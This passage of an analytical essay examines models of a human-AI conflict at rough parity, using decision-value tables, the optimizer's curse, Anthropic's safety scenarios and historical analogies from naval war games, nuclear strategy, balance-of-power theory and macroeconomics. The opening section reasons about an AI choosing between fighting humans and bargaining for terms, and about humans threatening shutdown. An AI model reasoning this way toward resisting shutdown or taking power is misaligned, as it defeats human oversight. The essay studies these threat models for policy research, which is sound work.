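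Such a limit would be hardest to negotiate when growth was fastest. In the example where war destroys 20 percent of what is at stake, an AI with even odds expects to get 40 percent by fighting now. If it could safely wait a year at the fastest growth rate, it would expect 73 percent, so it would want at least that much to stay at its present strength. Humans could get better terms only by making waiting dangerous, for instance with a credible threat to shut the AI down immediately. They would also need to recognise that the AI had entered the range of rough parity, which would be difficult because a single time-horizon estimate can be uncertain by more than the width of that range.

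Eleven months is also very little time to write laws, negotiate treaties between rival governments and build tools to check whether an AI is keeping its word. If the crossing were that fast, humans could probably use only the terms and enforcement methods they had prepared beforehand.

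## Reasons to study a scenario that is not the likeliest

Rough parity could be brief and unlikely and still be worth studying if research on it would make an unusually large difference should it occur. Salib and Goldstein give this potential impact as one reason for setting aside AIs that are too weak to worry about or too strong to stop.

### Probability times decision value

The value of working on a scenario is its probability times its decision value. In the invented example below, the decision value is how much one unit of work would raise the chance of a good outcome if the scenario came about, so 0.05 means five percentage points.

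| AI's power | Probability | Decision value | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.45 | 0.001 | 0.00045 | 14% |
| Comparable to humans | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 78% |
| Overwhelming | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.00025 | 8% |

Comparable power is by far the least likely of these scenarios, but it accounts for 78 percent of the value. That share depends mostly on the decision value of 0.05, which nobody has measured. If the true figure is a tenth of that, the share falls to 26 percent and the weak case has the largest share, at 47 percent. Even a sixfold overestimate would put the weak case ahead. The probability of 0.05 is also a guess, because we cannot tell from measurements of AI progress how long the middle range would last.

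Even someone who accepts all these numbers should not work only on the comparable case, because the more people already study a scenario, the less another researcher can add. If the second unit of work on any scenario adds half as much as the first, the third adds a third as much as the first, and so on, then the best plan divides the work in proportion to the last column, so about a fifth goes to the other two scenarios.

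Work that helps in one scenario can do harm in another. Property rights might prevent a war at rough parity but help an AI grow beyond parity. If work on such rights raised the chance of a good outcome by 0.05 in the comparable case and lowered it by 0.006 in the overwhelming case, it would do more harm than good, because the overwhelming case is ten times as likely.

### Why effort may count most near even odds

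The contest function gives a reason to expect a high decision value near parity. Let *p* be the human chance of winning. Under the ratio formula, a small percentage increase in human resources raises *p* by about that percentage multiplied by

*m* × *p*(1 − *p*).

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at even odds, where it equals 0.25, and falls to about 0.01 when one side has a 99 percent chance of winning. With *m* at 1, 10 percent more resources would raise the human chance of winning from 50 to 52.4 percent. The same increase would raise a 10 percent chance only to 10.9 percent, and a 1 percent chance only to 1.1 percent.

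Effort therefore counts about 25 times as much at even odds as against an AI with a 99 percent chance of winning. The table assumes a factor of 100 between the comparable and overwhelming cases. This formula alone gives that factor only if the overwhelming AI has about a 99.75 percent chance of winning.

The formula also helps explain how a short period could matter a lot. Suppose the ratio of AI power to human power grows at a steady rate, and a decisive war is equally likely to start at any time. Then half of the total effect that extra human resources could have falls in the period when the AI's chance of winning is between 25 and 75 percent. That period is only about a quarter of the time the AI takes to go from a 1 percent chance to a 99 percent chance. Both fractions hold for any value of *m*.

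However, this argument applies only to work that changes who would win a fight. Alignment research might matter most if AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, because in Mohseni's model, humans who can neither help nor hurt an AI depend entirely on how much it cares about them. Researchers would have to do that work while AI was still weak, so people may be best able to act before AI reaches the level of power at which their actions matter most.

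### How the choice of scenario can go wrong

Modellers may choose to study even odds because they are easier to analyse, even if another scenario is more likely. A modeller who treats the two sides as interchangeable has to specify only four payoffs in a two-by-two table instead of eight, and does not have to defend an estimate of the AI's strength.

The streetlight effect, searching where it is easiest to look, is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a man's lost keys have a 10 percent chance of being under a streetlight, where an hour's search would find them 90 percent of the time. Otherwise they are in the dark, where an hour's search would find them 5 percent of the time. He should start under the light, because an hour there has a 9 percent chance of success, compared with 4.5 percent in the dark. If he finds nothing, a second hour there has only about a 1 percent chance, so he should move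 to the dark. Similarly, it may make sense to derive the easy results about parity first, but not to keep producing them indefinitely.

A researcher who compares several scenarios also has to worry about the optimizer's curse, the tendency to overrate the option that looks best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options that are all worth zero. An analyst's estimate of each is right on average but has a standard error of one unit. The analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, which is 0.85 units too high on average because the highest estimate usually has an error in its favour.

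The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, but it weakens less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction fixed an error in their simulation. If the true values are one unit apart, the analyst picks the best option 73 percent of the time but overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average, instead of the 0.22 in the original paper. The overestimate almost disappears when the values are three units apart.

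Companies that test changes to their products have the same problem. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that the estimated effects of the changes companies choose to launch are often too high.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, points out that choosing the option with the highest estimate need not be a bad decision, though it is a mistake to take that estimate at face value. But if some estimates are less reliable than others, correcting them can change which option looks best. The usual correction, shrinkage, moves each estimate towards a typical value, and the less reliable ones further.

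In the example of the three levels of AI power, suppose a typical decision value is 0.001, and the estimates are rough enough that each should move halfway to that value on a logarithmic scale. The comparable case's decision value then falls from 0.05 to about 0.007, and its share of the total falls from 78 to 31 percent. The weak case then has the largest share, at 39 percent. Parity would still be worth some work, but it would no longer be the obvious priority.

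Researchers may also choose parity because it gives interesting results. A model in which the AI always wins may have little to analyse, but when the odds are close to even, a small change in the payoffs can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) describes economic theorists who admit off the record that they are only playing a game with other theorists, and compares this to chess, which was once a model of warfare but no longer represents anything outside the game.

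A preference for striking results can also mislead readers. Suppose 10 of 100 plausible versions of a model give a striking result, and modellers publish all 10 but only 9 of the other 90. More than half of the published versions would then give the striking result, and readers might think it was robust.

Convenient assumptions do less damage if readers remember them, but Pfleiderer complains that people often forget the assumptions behind "chameleon" models. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss 2014) quotes a passage in which a theorist builds a "bookshelf model" and finds that certain assumptions imply a conclusion X. Other people then write that the theorist "shows that X", and some readers come to treat X as a plausible statement about the world. If a sceptic questions the assumptions, defenders reply that all models have unrealistic assumptions, or that people should take X seriously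 until data refute it.

Parity models could easily be misused in the same way. In Salib and Goldstein's model, trade can make peace stable between two equal sides, given certain payoffs and no known end to the trading. A policy brief that cited the model as showing that AI rights prevent war would leave out these conditions. If critics had to wait for data to refute the claim, it would stand indefinitely, since direct evidence would have to come from an actual conflict between humans and AI. In a passage reproduced in the Japanese blog post *カメレオン* (2014), Pfleiderer advises people who use a model to understand the economy not to ignore what they already know about the real world.

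The fact that studying parity could improve decisions is no reason to treat the results as forecasts. If a model gives a 40 percent chance of war at rough parity, and parity has a 5 percent chance of arising, the parity scenario adds only 2 percentage points to the overall chance of war.

### The dispute over convenient assumptions

AI safety researchers have used similar reasoning about how hard alignment is. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are largely sufficient. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control an AI that is broadly more capable than humans, so safety is essentially unsolvable. In intermediate ones, AI could cause a catastrophe, but enough focused work can prevent it.

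Anthropic expected safety research to have the most impact in the intermediate scenarios, but it also planned for others. If the pessimistic view proved right, its job would be to gather evidence that safety methods do not work and to raise the alarm. Because the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful AI existed, it concluded that it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. It also acknowledged that its aims conflicted, because safety research on the most advanced models could speed up the deployment of dangerous ones.

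This argument does not directly apply to the balance of power. An AI could be easy to align and overwhelmingly strong, or hard to align and weak, so a defender of parity models has to show separately that work on parity would have an unusually large effect. It is still unclear which of Anthropic's scenarios is correct. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a later essay from inside Anthropic, finds little evidence against the view that alignment is about as difficult as the Apollo programme.

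Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* addresses people who think humanity is very likely doomed. Its advice comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where a player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will almost always lose. The player does better to work out which cards could still win the game and plan for drawing one of them, even if that is unlikely. Someone might use this advice to defend parity models, arguing that humans should plan for an AI they have some chance of beating.

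Ladish's essay responds to Yudkowsky's warning against planning around convenient assumptions. Yudkowsky argues that people rarely stop at one such assumption. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they reason that they are doomed anyway if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. Before long they are planning for a world very unlike the real one.

Further assumptions can quickly reduce the value of studying the comparable case in the table of AI power. Suppose work on that case helps only if three further assumptions also hold, for example that the AIs act as one player, that their power stays level, and that they respect court rulings. If each has a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it, the probability that the case occurs and the work helps falls from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent, and the case's share of the value falls from 78 to 31 percent.

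A natural reply is that humanity should still bet on the worlds it can save, however unlikely they are. Yudkowsky doubts that, if humanity survives, it will be because such a bet succeeded. He thinks it more likely that people will have kept working on the situation they were really in, and so been ready to use good luck that nobody had predicted. He also thinks that desperate schemes take resources away from this work and are usually harmful in themselves.

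Ladish agrees that people should not condition on "comfortable improbabilities", but distinguishes these from things that must go right for humanity to survive. A successful plan will probably need several such things, and it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others may well fail. Ladish says people who cannot see any way to win should spend their time looking for one. Ladish thinks the two of them recommend the same strategy and disagree mainly about which description of it keeps people motivated.

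Rough parity is not clearly necessary for a good outcome, since humans could also do well if AI stayed weak, or if it became overwhelmingly strong but cared about them. How likely parity is depends heavily on how the modeller words the assumption. A long period of even odds may be very unlikely, but AI will quite likely pass through the middle range at some point if it keeps improving without a sudden jump. A study of what humans should do during that passage needs a much weaker assumption than a model in which parity lasts.

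People may also disagree about where to work partly because they measure success differently. According to Ladish, Yudkowsky wants people to maximise the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 percent counts for as much as raising it from 50 to 67 percent. The scale cancels out the term *p*(1 − *p*), so even odds no longer have special importance. Using it may help people keep going when the odds are terrible, but going from 50 to 67 percent would add about 17 times as much to the chance of survival as going from 1 to 2 percent.

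### What a parity modeller would have to do

The biologist Richard Levins argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that no manageable model can be as general, realistic and precise as one would like. To check whether a conclusion comes from a convenient assumption, he recommended studying the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways. If they all lead to a similar result, it probably does not depend on the details of any one model.

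Levins's example of a fragile result is the claim that species with a higher growth rate have smaller average populations. This claim follows from a standard equation in which the environment can support *K* animals, because a high growth rate *r* also makes the population shrink faster whenever it is above *K*. But if predators remove animals at a constant rate *q* per animal, the population settles at *K*(1 − *q*/*r*), which increases with *r*. If *q* is 0.1, raising *r* from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the population from 50 to 75 percent of *K*.

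Someone modelling parity would similarly have to try different kinds of model, not just different odds of winning. Most payoff matrices and bargaining models of human-AI conflict treat each side as a single player, so their agreement on a result is little evidence that this simplification is safe. A proper test would include at least one model with rival factions on each side.

Sugden sees a model as an imaginary world, not a simplified picture of the real one. Applying its lessons to the real world requires an inductive inference, and people can be more confident in that inference if the imaginary world is a credible account of what could have been true.

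One of Sugden's examples is the economist George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. In the model, only sellers know how good their cars are, and every car is worth 50 percent more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. If car values are evenly distributed from zero upwards, the average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody buys. The same happens at every other price. People do buy used cars, but Sugden thinks the model shows in extreme form a tendency that real markets could have.

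Consistent assumptions are not enough to make such a world credible. *Introduction on Modeling* quotes Sugden as writing that "they must also cohere with what is known about causal processes". Someone modelling parity would therefore have to explain who supplies the AI's electricity, why its owners cannot switch it off, and what stops it from quickly becoming more powerful than humans. If an enforced limit on computing power keeps the two sides level, the model should include that limit and the AI's reasons for evading it.

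The economist Dani Rodrik suggests a related test in an interview with Prospect. A model captures only one of many causal effects, and is most useful where that effect dominates. Fear of a surprise attack might dominate if whichever side struck first would win, but it would matter much less to an AI that could win even if humans struck first.

Some models make no claim about the real world. Sugden (2023), in *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*, defends using models to test whether abstract concepts fit together. He sees little or no scientific value in starting from an observed regularity and searching for assumptions, however unrealistic, that let standard theory explain it. Searching for payoffs that make peace with AI possible would be open to much the same criticism. A modeller could defend a parity model as a study of concepts, but would have to give further reasons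 to think it applied before using it to recommend a law.

Modellers can also explore many scenarios before choosing one. Steven Bankes's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (RAND, 1993) distinguishes two uses of models. One is to combine what people know about a system into a single model that predicts how it will behave. The other, exploratory modelling, is to run many computational experiments to help people reason about a system they are very unsure about. Bankes stresses that each run's output is conditional on its assumptions.

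Nobody can run every possible case, so modellers still have to choose which ones to run. *Validation of exploratory modeling* treats this choice as the method's central problem and recommends checking the whole research strategy instead of each model. A parity modeller could do this by deciding beforehand which odds, growth rates and levels of destruction to test, then reporting all the results, including the uninteresting ones.

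*Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* combines exploratory modelling with methods that Bankes, Robert Lempert and others developed for making decisions under deep uncertainty. These methods look for a policy that does acceptably well across many possible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. The following table gives invented chances of a good outcome under three policies:

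| Policy | Weak AI | Comparable AI | Overwhelming AI | Largest shortfall from the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property rights for AIs | 88% | 70% | 5% | 20 points |
| A limit on AI computing power | 85% | 55% | 25% | 15 points |
| No change | 90% | 20% | 5% | 50 points |

Someone who studied only the comparable case would choose property rights, but someone who wanted to avoid a large shortfall in any scenario would choose the limit. Under the earlier probabilities of 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5, the limit also does best on average, giving a 53.5 percent chance of a good outcome compared with 45.6 percent for property rights.

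The modeller can then find the probability at which the choice changes. With the weak case held at 45 percent, property rights do better on average only if the comparable case is more than about 28 percent likely. Supporters of property rights would therefore have to argue either that comparable power is several times likelier than the 5 percent assumed here, or that the table's estimates of how the policies would perform are wrong.

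## War games, nuclear strategy and the balance of power as modelling choices

Strategists often have to choose which conflict to study before they know which one they will face. American naval officers between the world wars, nuclear analysts in the 1950s and international relations theorists all gave much of their attention to roughly equal opponents. Enough time has passed to judge how well that choice worked.

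### Fleet battles against Britain

Between 1919 and 1941, the US Naval War College trained officers largely through war games. In strategic games, two teams plotted a whole campaign on charts. In tactical games, they moved model battleships less than an inch long across a tiled floor, and each move stood for three minutes of battle. Working out the gunfire for one move took 45 calculations.

In its war games, the Naval War College planned its campaigns mainly against Japan, which officers thought the most likely enemy, but fought most of its big battles against Britain. Britain had the fleet closest in strength to the American one, though the two countries were on good terms and war between them was unlikely. According to the historian Vlahos's *The Blue Sword* (1980), Japan was the opponent in 127 of 136 strategic games. Britain was the opponent in 52 of 106 tactical games, compared with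 49 for Japan, and in 48 of the 71 that brought two lines of battleships together.

Vlahos thinks officers chose Britain for those battles because it was the toughest opponent available and because they admired the Royal Navy's history of victories. A 1922 treaty left Britain with 22 battleships and battlecruisers and the United States with 18. A 1930 treaty set the number at 15 for each of them and nine for Japan.

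Playing against such a strong fleet exposed weaknesses in the American one. In a 1923 game the Americans lost all 18 of their battleships, while the British lost less than 40 percent of theirs. In a later game the staff removed four British ships before the fighting started, to give the Americans some chance, but the Americans still lost badly. In 1925 Captain J. M. Reeves, who ran the college's tactics department, blamed inferior guns and armour at long range. Over the next decade the navy modernised nine battleships, and by 1937 Reeves could report that the fleet was able to hit an enemy 30,000 yards away. In a 1938 game, 12 British ships and only four American ones suffered heavy damage.

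A much weaker opponent might not have revealed the problem, because the Americans could have won despite it. A close match is a sensitive test because a small difference in guns or armour can decide the result.

It is just as sensitive to errors. The naval historian Norman Friedman, speaking in the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), a webinar, said that Admiral William Sims, the college's president after the First World War, credited British guns with much more power than they had. Sims wanted to show that the 1922 treaty was a bad deal, and the American fleet did rather better once someone put in the right figures. If the games of 1923 to 1925 used similar figures, part of the American inferiority was imaginary. (The navy would still have gained from shooting accurately at longer range.)

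### How distance made Japan a close match

Japan was the weaker naval power, but the American fleet would have had to cross the Pacific to fight it. Under Lanchester's square law, a standard simplification of gunnery battles, a fleet's strength is the square of its number of ships. If 15 American battleships met nine equally good Japanese ones, the Americans would win with √(15² − 9²) = 12 ships left. If only seven of the American ships were fit to fight after the crossing, Japan would win with between five and six left.

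Seven is the number that crossed undamaged in a 1933 game that Vlahos describes. Under the existing plan, the fleet would steam straight to the Philippines to relieve Manila. Friedman says the Americans won that year's big game, as they usually did, but the college's evaluator noticed that most of their battleships had underwater damage. The Philippines had no dock that could repair them, while the Japanese ships could go home to their dockyards. After reading this, the head of the navy changed the plan to a step-by-step advance from one island base to the next. (The idea was not new. Vlahos reports that the college had proposed an advance through the islands in 1911.)

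The games against Japan therefore included many close fights too. Vlahos's list has several short exercises from the 1930s in which seven or eight American battleships met nine Japanese ones. But this near-equality was a result of the analysis, because the players started with a large American advantage and lost it to distance, damage and the lack of docks. A modeller who had assumed two equal fleets would have had no reason to ask about docks, and so would have missed the finding that changed the plan.

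An analyst modelling a conflict between humans and an AI can assume even odds, or start from each side's resources and work out what would bring the odds close to even. The second method takes more work, but it shows what the parity depends on.

### Whether the games prepared officers for the war they fought

Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, told students at the Naval War College in 1960 that after so many war games against Japan, "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". A Hoover Institution essay that quotes this remark calls the resulting picture of the college a myth, since navy leaders often ignored its games. In another Hoover essay, Jon Scott Logel, who teaches war gaming at the college, says the war differed fundamentally from the one its officers had expected. He thinks the games worked by giving officers "habits of mind" for making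 decisions under uncertainty.

Officers had rehearsed a great battleship action against Britain, but it never took place. Hone (2009), in *U.S. Navy Surface Battle Doctrine and Victory in the Pacific*, says that the two years after Pearl Harbor offered few chances to use the navy's plans for a major fleet battle. These plans were detailed and flexible, but the navy had written very little common guidance for small groups of ships and left that to individual commanders. This worked when a commander had time to drill his ships, as at Cape Esperance in October 1942. A month later, in the battles for Guadalcanal, the navy threw ships together and suffered severe losses.

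Most of the college's tactical games against Japan involved small detachments, often fighting at night or in narrow waters, so officers had practised the kind of battle they lost at Guadalcanal. They lacked a doctrine that officers who had not worked together could share. The navy could have written one while still playing as many games against Britain, so those games against an equal fleet are a poor explanation for the losses. In 1943 the Pacific Fleet issued a manual that filled this gap. Powers partly blames the surface fleet for failing to adapt when it met a kind of fight it had not expected.

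The war games could not have prepared the navy for radar, whichever opponent they used. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves*, the navy had no working radar sets before 1940 and the games had no rules for them, so ships went into battle in 1942 with unclear guidance on when to turn their radar on.

Some of what officers learned did carry over. Hone finds that the basic principles of the pre-war battle plans, such as concentrating forces and attacking with several kinds of weapon at once, survived the change from battleships to aircraft carriers. Rules about aircraft took up a quarter of the 1930s rulebook, far more than rules about gunfire. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Friedman says the games taught officers who were not pilots what aircraft could do. One of them was Raymond Spruance, a cruiser specialist who later commanded carriers. Friedman contrasts this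 with the British naval college, which offered one game and one lecture on naval aviation, and whose navy had an unimpressive record in the air. The comparison is weak evidence because the Royal Air Force controlled British naval aviation for most of the period.

Historians disagree about how much the games contributed to victory. Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, calls their contribution enormous and perhaps decisive. Lillard (2013), in *Playing War*, thinks they were not particularly innovative but mattered because almost everyone played them for two decades. Logel complains that accounts of the games have been "chameleon-like", changing to suit whoever is promoting war gaming at the time. Pfleiderer also compares economic models to chameleons when their users forget the assumptions.

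I would credit the equal fleet with only part of this. The lessons about aircraft, supply and docks came from playing many kinds of game, and most of them did not require Britain as the opponent. The games against Britain added a hard test of the battleships, for a kind of battle that never happened.

### Nuclear strategists and the side that was ahead

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that the nuclear balance was not automatic, at a time when many Americans assumed that a major war was almost impossible because nuclear weapons let each side destroy the other. A country deters an attack only if enough of its weapons would survive to strike back, and a surprise attack might destroy American bombers on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's response to the paper, also titled *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, described this as judging a force by what would be left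 of it after an attack.

An invented example shows why a lead in numbers might not be enough. Suppose 100 bombers are spread evenly over some bases, and each enemy missile has a 70 percent chance of destroying the base it is aimed at. The table gives the average number of bombers that survive a surprise attack:

| | Attack with 4 missiles | Attack with 40 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bombers on 20 bases | 86 | 9 |
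| 200 bombers on 20 bases | 172 | 18 |
| 100 bombers on 80 bases | 97 | 65 |

Spreading the bombers over four times as many bases saves far more of them from a 40-missile attack than doubling the number of bombers does. A country with many more weapons than its enemy can still be vulnerable if it keeps them in a few places.

Thomas Schelling modelled a related danger in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If striking first is much better than being struck, each side may attack only because it fears the other is about to. In Schelling's basic model, both sides are in the same position, and the game is a stag hunt.

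The real balance was very unequal. According to the usual later estimates, the United States had about 18,000 nuclear warheads in 1960 and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The United States also had more than 1,500 strategic bombers, while the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 that could reach America.

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in missiles. Intelligence estimates allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years, and politicians warned of a "missile gap". By 1961 the estimators had cut their figures sharply. A *National Intelligence Estimate* from that year, published by the State Department, attributes the small Soviet force to a decision to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better one. It forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. A later estimate, also published by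 the State Department, found that the Soviet Union had deployed only four launchers for its first type of missile, all at one site. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, credits technology, chiefly satellites that could photograph Soviet territory, with settling the question.

The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* admits that its estimates contributed to the crisis, but denies that they caused it.

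Wohlstetter's argument required the Soviet Union to have enough missiles to threaten American bases, but not more missiles than the United States. In the table, an attack with 40 missiles nearly wipes out the bombers on 20 bases, while an attack with four leaves 86 bombers. The advice to protect the bombers was still reasonable, because protecting them would have cost little compared with losing them and the Soviet force was bound to grow. The error did more to undermine claims about urgency and demands for larger forces.

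### What the equal model hid, and the defence of looking ahead

When forces are unequal, the stronger side has reason to strike at a lower perceived risk of being attacked than the weaker side, as in the unequal version of Salib and Goldstein's trade game. In 1960, the United States plausibly had more to gain from striking first than the Soviet Union did. Someone who thought only about equal forces, or about a Soviet surprise attack, could easily overlook how threatening the American lead looked to Soviet leaders.

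A large lead also gives the weaker side a reason to find a quick way to catch up. Many historians think this was one of Nikita Khrushchev's motives for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962, since shorter-range weapons could reach American cities from there. A model that begins with two equal forces leaves out this motive.

As with the naval games, some analysts also studied the likelier case, which here was American superiority. William Kaufmann and others at RAND, the research institute where Wohlstetter worked, studied "counterforce" attacks on an enemy's weapons, a strategy that makes most sense for a country with a big lead.

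The best defence of the work on mutual vulnerability is that it was forward-looking. *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1959) plans for a period in which the United States and the Soviet Union might both have large numbers of protected missiles, and examines whether such forces would make deterrence stable without further effort. The Soviet Union caught up in intercontinental missiles around 1970 and in total warheads later in the 1970s. By then strategists had spent more than ten years thinking about how two vulnerable powers could avoid war.

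I give this defence a lot of weight, because Wohlstetter and Rowen named the condition they were planning for instead of describing it as already true. It also helped that parity lasted. Once each country could destroy the other even after being attacked, a lead in warheads no longer brought much advantage. Parity between humans and an AI might be much briefer.

Some readers drew an unexpected lesson from a model of mutual vulnerability. Air & Space Forces Magazine agreed with much of Wohlstetter's analysis and concluded that American strength had to be "overwhelming". Building up such strength is one possible response to the fear of losing weapons in a surprise attack. But in the table above, doubling the number of bombers is less effective than spreading them out, and it would also have frightened the other side more.

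### Europe as the normal case

Balance-of-power theory holds that when one state threatens to dominate, others combine against it or build up their own strength. In the best-known modern version, published in 1979, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that balances tend to form wherever several states want to survive and have no government above them. The theory allows states to be unequal but predicts that none will stay far ahead of all the others for long.

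Theorists had mostly built and tested this idea on modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. Europe was a natural choice because its records are good, most of the theorists came from Europe or America, and its wars shaped the world they lived in. For a theory about Europe, this would have been a reasonable domain assumption, one that limits where the results apply. But people went wrong when they treated the European pattern as the normal behaviour of states anywhere.

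*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined eight other cases covering more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance. In ancient China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another and united the country in 221 BCE. Rome came to dominate the Mediterranean, and China was by far the strongest power in East Asia for centuries.

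One of their explanations is that threatened states often fail to act together, since each would rather let the others do the fighting. Another is that some conquerors are better than others at governing what they have taken and using it for the next war.

The contest function shows how much these two things can matter. Suppose a rising state has 4 units of power and its four neighbours have 1.5 each. With the exponent *m* at 2, the rising state has a 31 percent chance of beating all four if they fight together. If it can attack them one at a time and gains no power from each conquest, its chance of beating them all is 59 percent. If it adds each victim's full power to its own, the chance rises to 76 percent. The initial distribution of power is the same in all three cases, so we can't predict whether a balance will survive from the strength of each state alone.

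With *m* at 1 and full absorption, the rising state has a 40 percent chance of defeating its neighbours whether it fights them together or one at a time. Failing to form a coalition is therefore most dangerous when a lead in power is decisive.

Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, written just after its author had reviewed four books on the subject, concludes that the stronger versions of balance-of-power theory cannot survive the evidence. A weaker version might, but only if it separates the pressures Waltz described from his predictions about results. States may well try to balance against a threat, and may care a great deal about relative power, without a balance coming about.

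That weaker version seems right to me, but it drops the prediction that would have made parity a good default assumption. Defenders could also object to the choice of cases. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects studies of successful and failed balancing, but they aren't a random sample of history. Eight cases are enough to refute a universal tendency, but not to estimate how often balances form.

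Governments, companies and rival AIs might unite against the strongest AI, but they would face the same problem, because each would have a reason to leave the burden to the others or make a separate deal. An AI that could quickly put captured computers to use would resemble the conqueror that absorbs its victims' full power.

### What separated the helpful choices from the harmful ones

The likelihood of each situation explains little about how modelling it turned out. War with Britain was the least likely of the three, yet studying it seems to have done little harm. The European balance of power had existed for long periods, but modelling it misled theorists more.

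One difference between the three fields is whether anyone also studied the alternatives. Newport's officers fought Britain on the game floor and Japan on the charts, often in the same year, so they were unlikely to forget that the two problems were different. RAND had people working on both mutual vulnerability and American superiority. Balance-of-power theorists took the idea and most of their evidence from Europe, and they gave much less attention to systems in which one state had taken over.

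How people used the results also mattered. An officer who learned to coordinate ships and aircraft in a game against Britain could use that skill against Japan. Spreading out bombers would have been sensible whether the Soviet Union had four missiles or 400. By contrast, a claim that the Soviet Union was ahead, or that a dominant state would always meet an effective coalition, was only as reliable as the facts behind it.

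These errors also took very different amounts of time to correct. The evaluator's report changed the Pacific plan eight years before the war, and satellites disproved the missile gap within about four years of the first alarming estimates. Nearly three decades passed between Waltz's book and the test by Wohlforth and colleagues. Nothing like a satellite photograph would show the balance of power in a conflict with AI, and a war could come before anyone found the mistake.

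## Economic and climate models built around a convenient or revealing case

Modellers' reasons for choosing the case they studied are better documented in two civilian fields. Before 2008, macroeconomists mostly modelled an economy close to its normal state, because they could solve the equations there. Climate scientists relied heavily on a scenario with very high emissions, partly because its effects stood out from natural climate variability.

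### Why economists modelled a calm economy

In *Where Danger Lurks* (2014), Olivier Blanchard, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, traces the first choice to the 1970s. In that decade, economists learned to solve models that assume rational expectations, meaning that people and firms forecast the future as well as they can. Such models are hard to solve because what people do now depends on what they expect, and what they should expect depends partly on what everyone does now.

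Economists made the problem manageable by staying near the steady state, the state an economy would settle into if nothing disturbed it. A smooth curve is almost straight close to any point, so they could replace curved relationships with straight ones. In the resulting linear models, a shock twice as large has exactly twice the effect. Suppose the economy recovers a fifth of its remaining lost output each year. Five years after a shock that lowers output by 1 percent, output is still 0.33 percent below normal, and after a 10 percent shock it is 3.3 percent below. In such a model, a disaster differs from an ordinary recession only in size, and the economy always recovers by itself.

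An invented example shows what this approach can miss. If house prices fall *f* percent below their normal level, let the loss of output, in percent, be

*f*/10 + (*f*/20)^6.

The first term is the straight line an economist would find at the steady state, where *f* is zero. The second represents bank failures and the loss of credit, and has little effect until prices have fallen a long way.

| Fall in house prices | Loss of output on the straight line | Actual loss of output |
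|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.02% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 3.0% | 14.4% |

If prices had never fallen by more than 10 percent in living memory, the straight line would have been wrong by at most 0.02 percentage points, too little to notice in economic statistics. Adding a term for curvature at the steady state wouldn't reduce this error, because the function has no curvature there. That may partly explain why, as Blanchard reports, the benign view survived even after economists learned to solve some nonlinear models.

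The straight line also understates the cost of rare disasters. It implies that a guaranteed 5 percent fall in prices and a one-in-six chance of a 30 percent fall both reduce output by 0.5 percent on average. With the actual function, the one-in-six chance reduces output by 2.4 percent on average. People in a linear model therefore have no reason to hold extra savings, or to demand extra capital from banks, as protection against a crash.

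### What Blanchard conceded

Economists knew that economies could malfunction badly, in situations Blanchard calls "dark corners". They taught students about bank runs, but often as a problem that deposit insurance had largely solved. They knew foreign investors had suddenly pulled out of Mexico and several Asian countries in the 1990s, but thought this happened only in emerging economies. They often blamed Japan's long slump on bad policy. With interest rates at about 4 percent, most central bankers believed they had plenty of room to cut.

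Blanchard's main concession is that economists' methods shaped their beliefs about the economy. Their techniques suited a world of regular, self-correcting fluctuations, and "we came to believe that this was indeed the way the world worked".

For about 25 years from the early 1980s, events seemed to confirm it, as output in most advanced economies became steadily less variable. But the calm led banks and regulators to underestimate risks, so the economy moved closer to the dark corners without anyone realising. In the example, heavier borrowing might change the 20 in the second term to 15. A 10 percent fall in prices would then reduce output by 1.09 percent instead of 1.02, a difference that would still be hard to detect, but a 20 percent fall would reduce it by 7.6 percent instead of 3.

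When the American housing boom ended, lenders pulled their money out of investment banks and other institutions that deposit insurance did not cover. Central banks cut interest rates to about zero, and in 2014 Blanchard wrote that rates had been stuck there for more than five years.

A few economists had objected much earlier. The Cambridge economist Frank Hahn used to tell Blanchard that linear models, including Blanchard's own, were "Mickey Mouse". According to Equitable Growth's *Trapped in the ‘Dark Corners’* (2014), Blanchard now sounded like a post-Keynesian of the 1980s, part of a school outside the mainstream that had been right all along.

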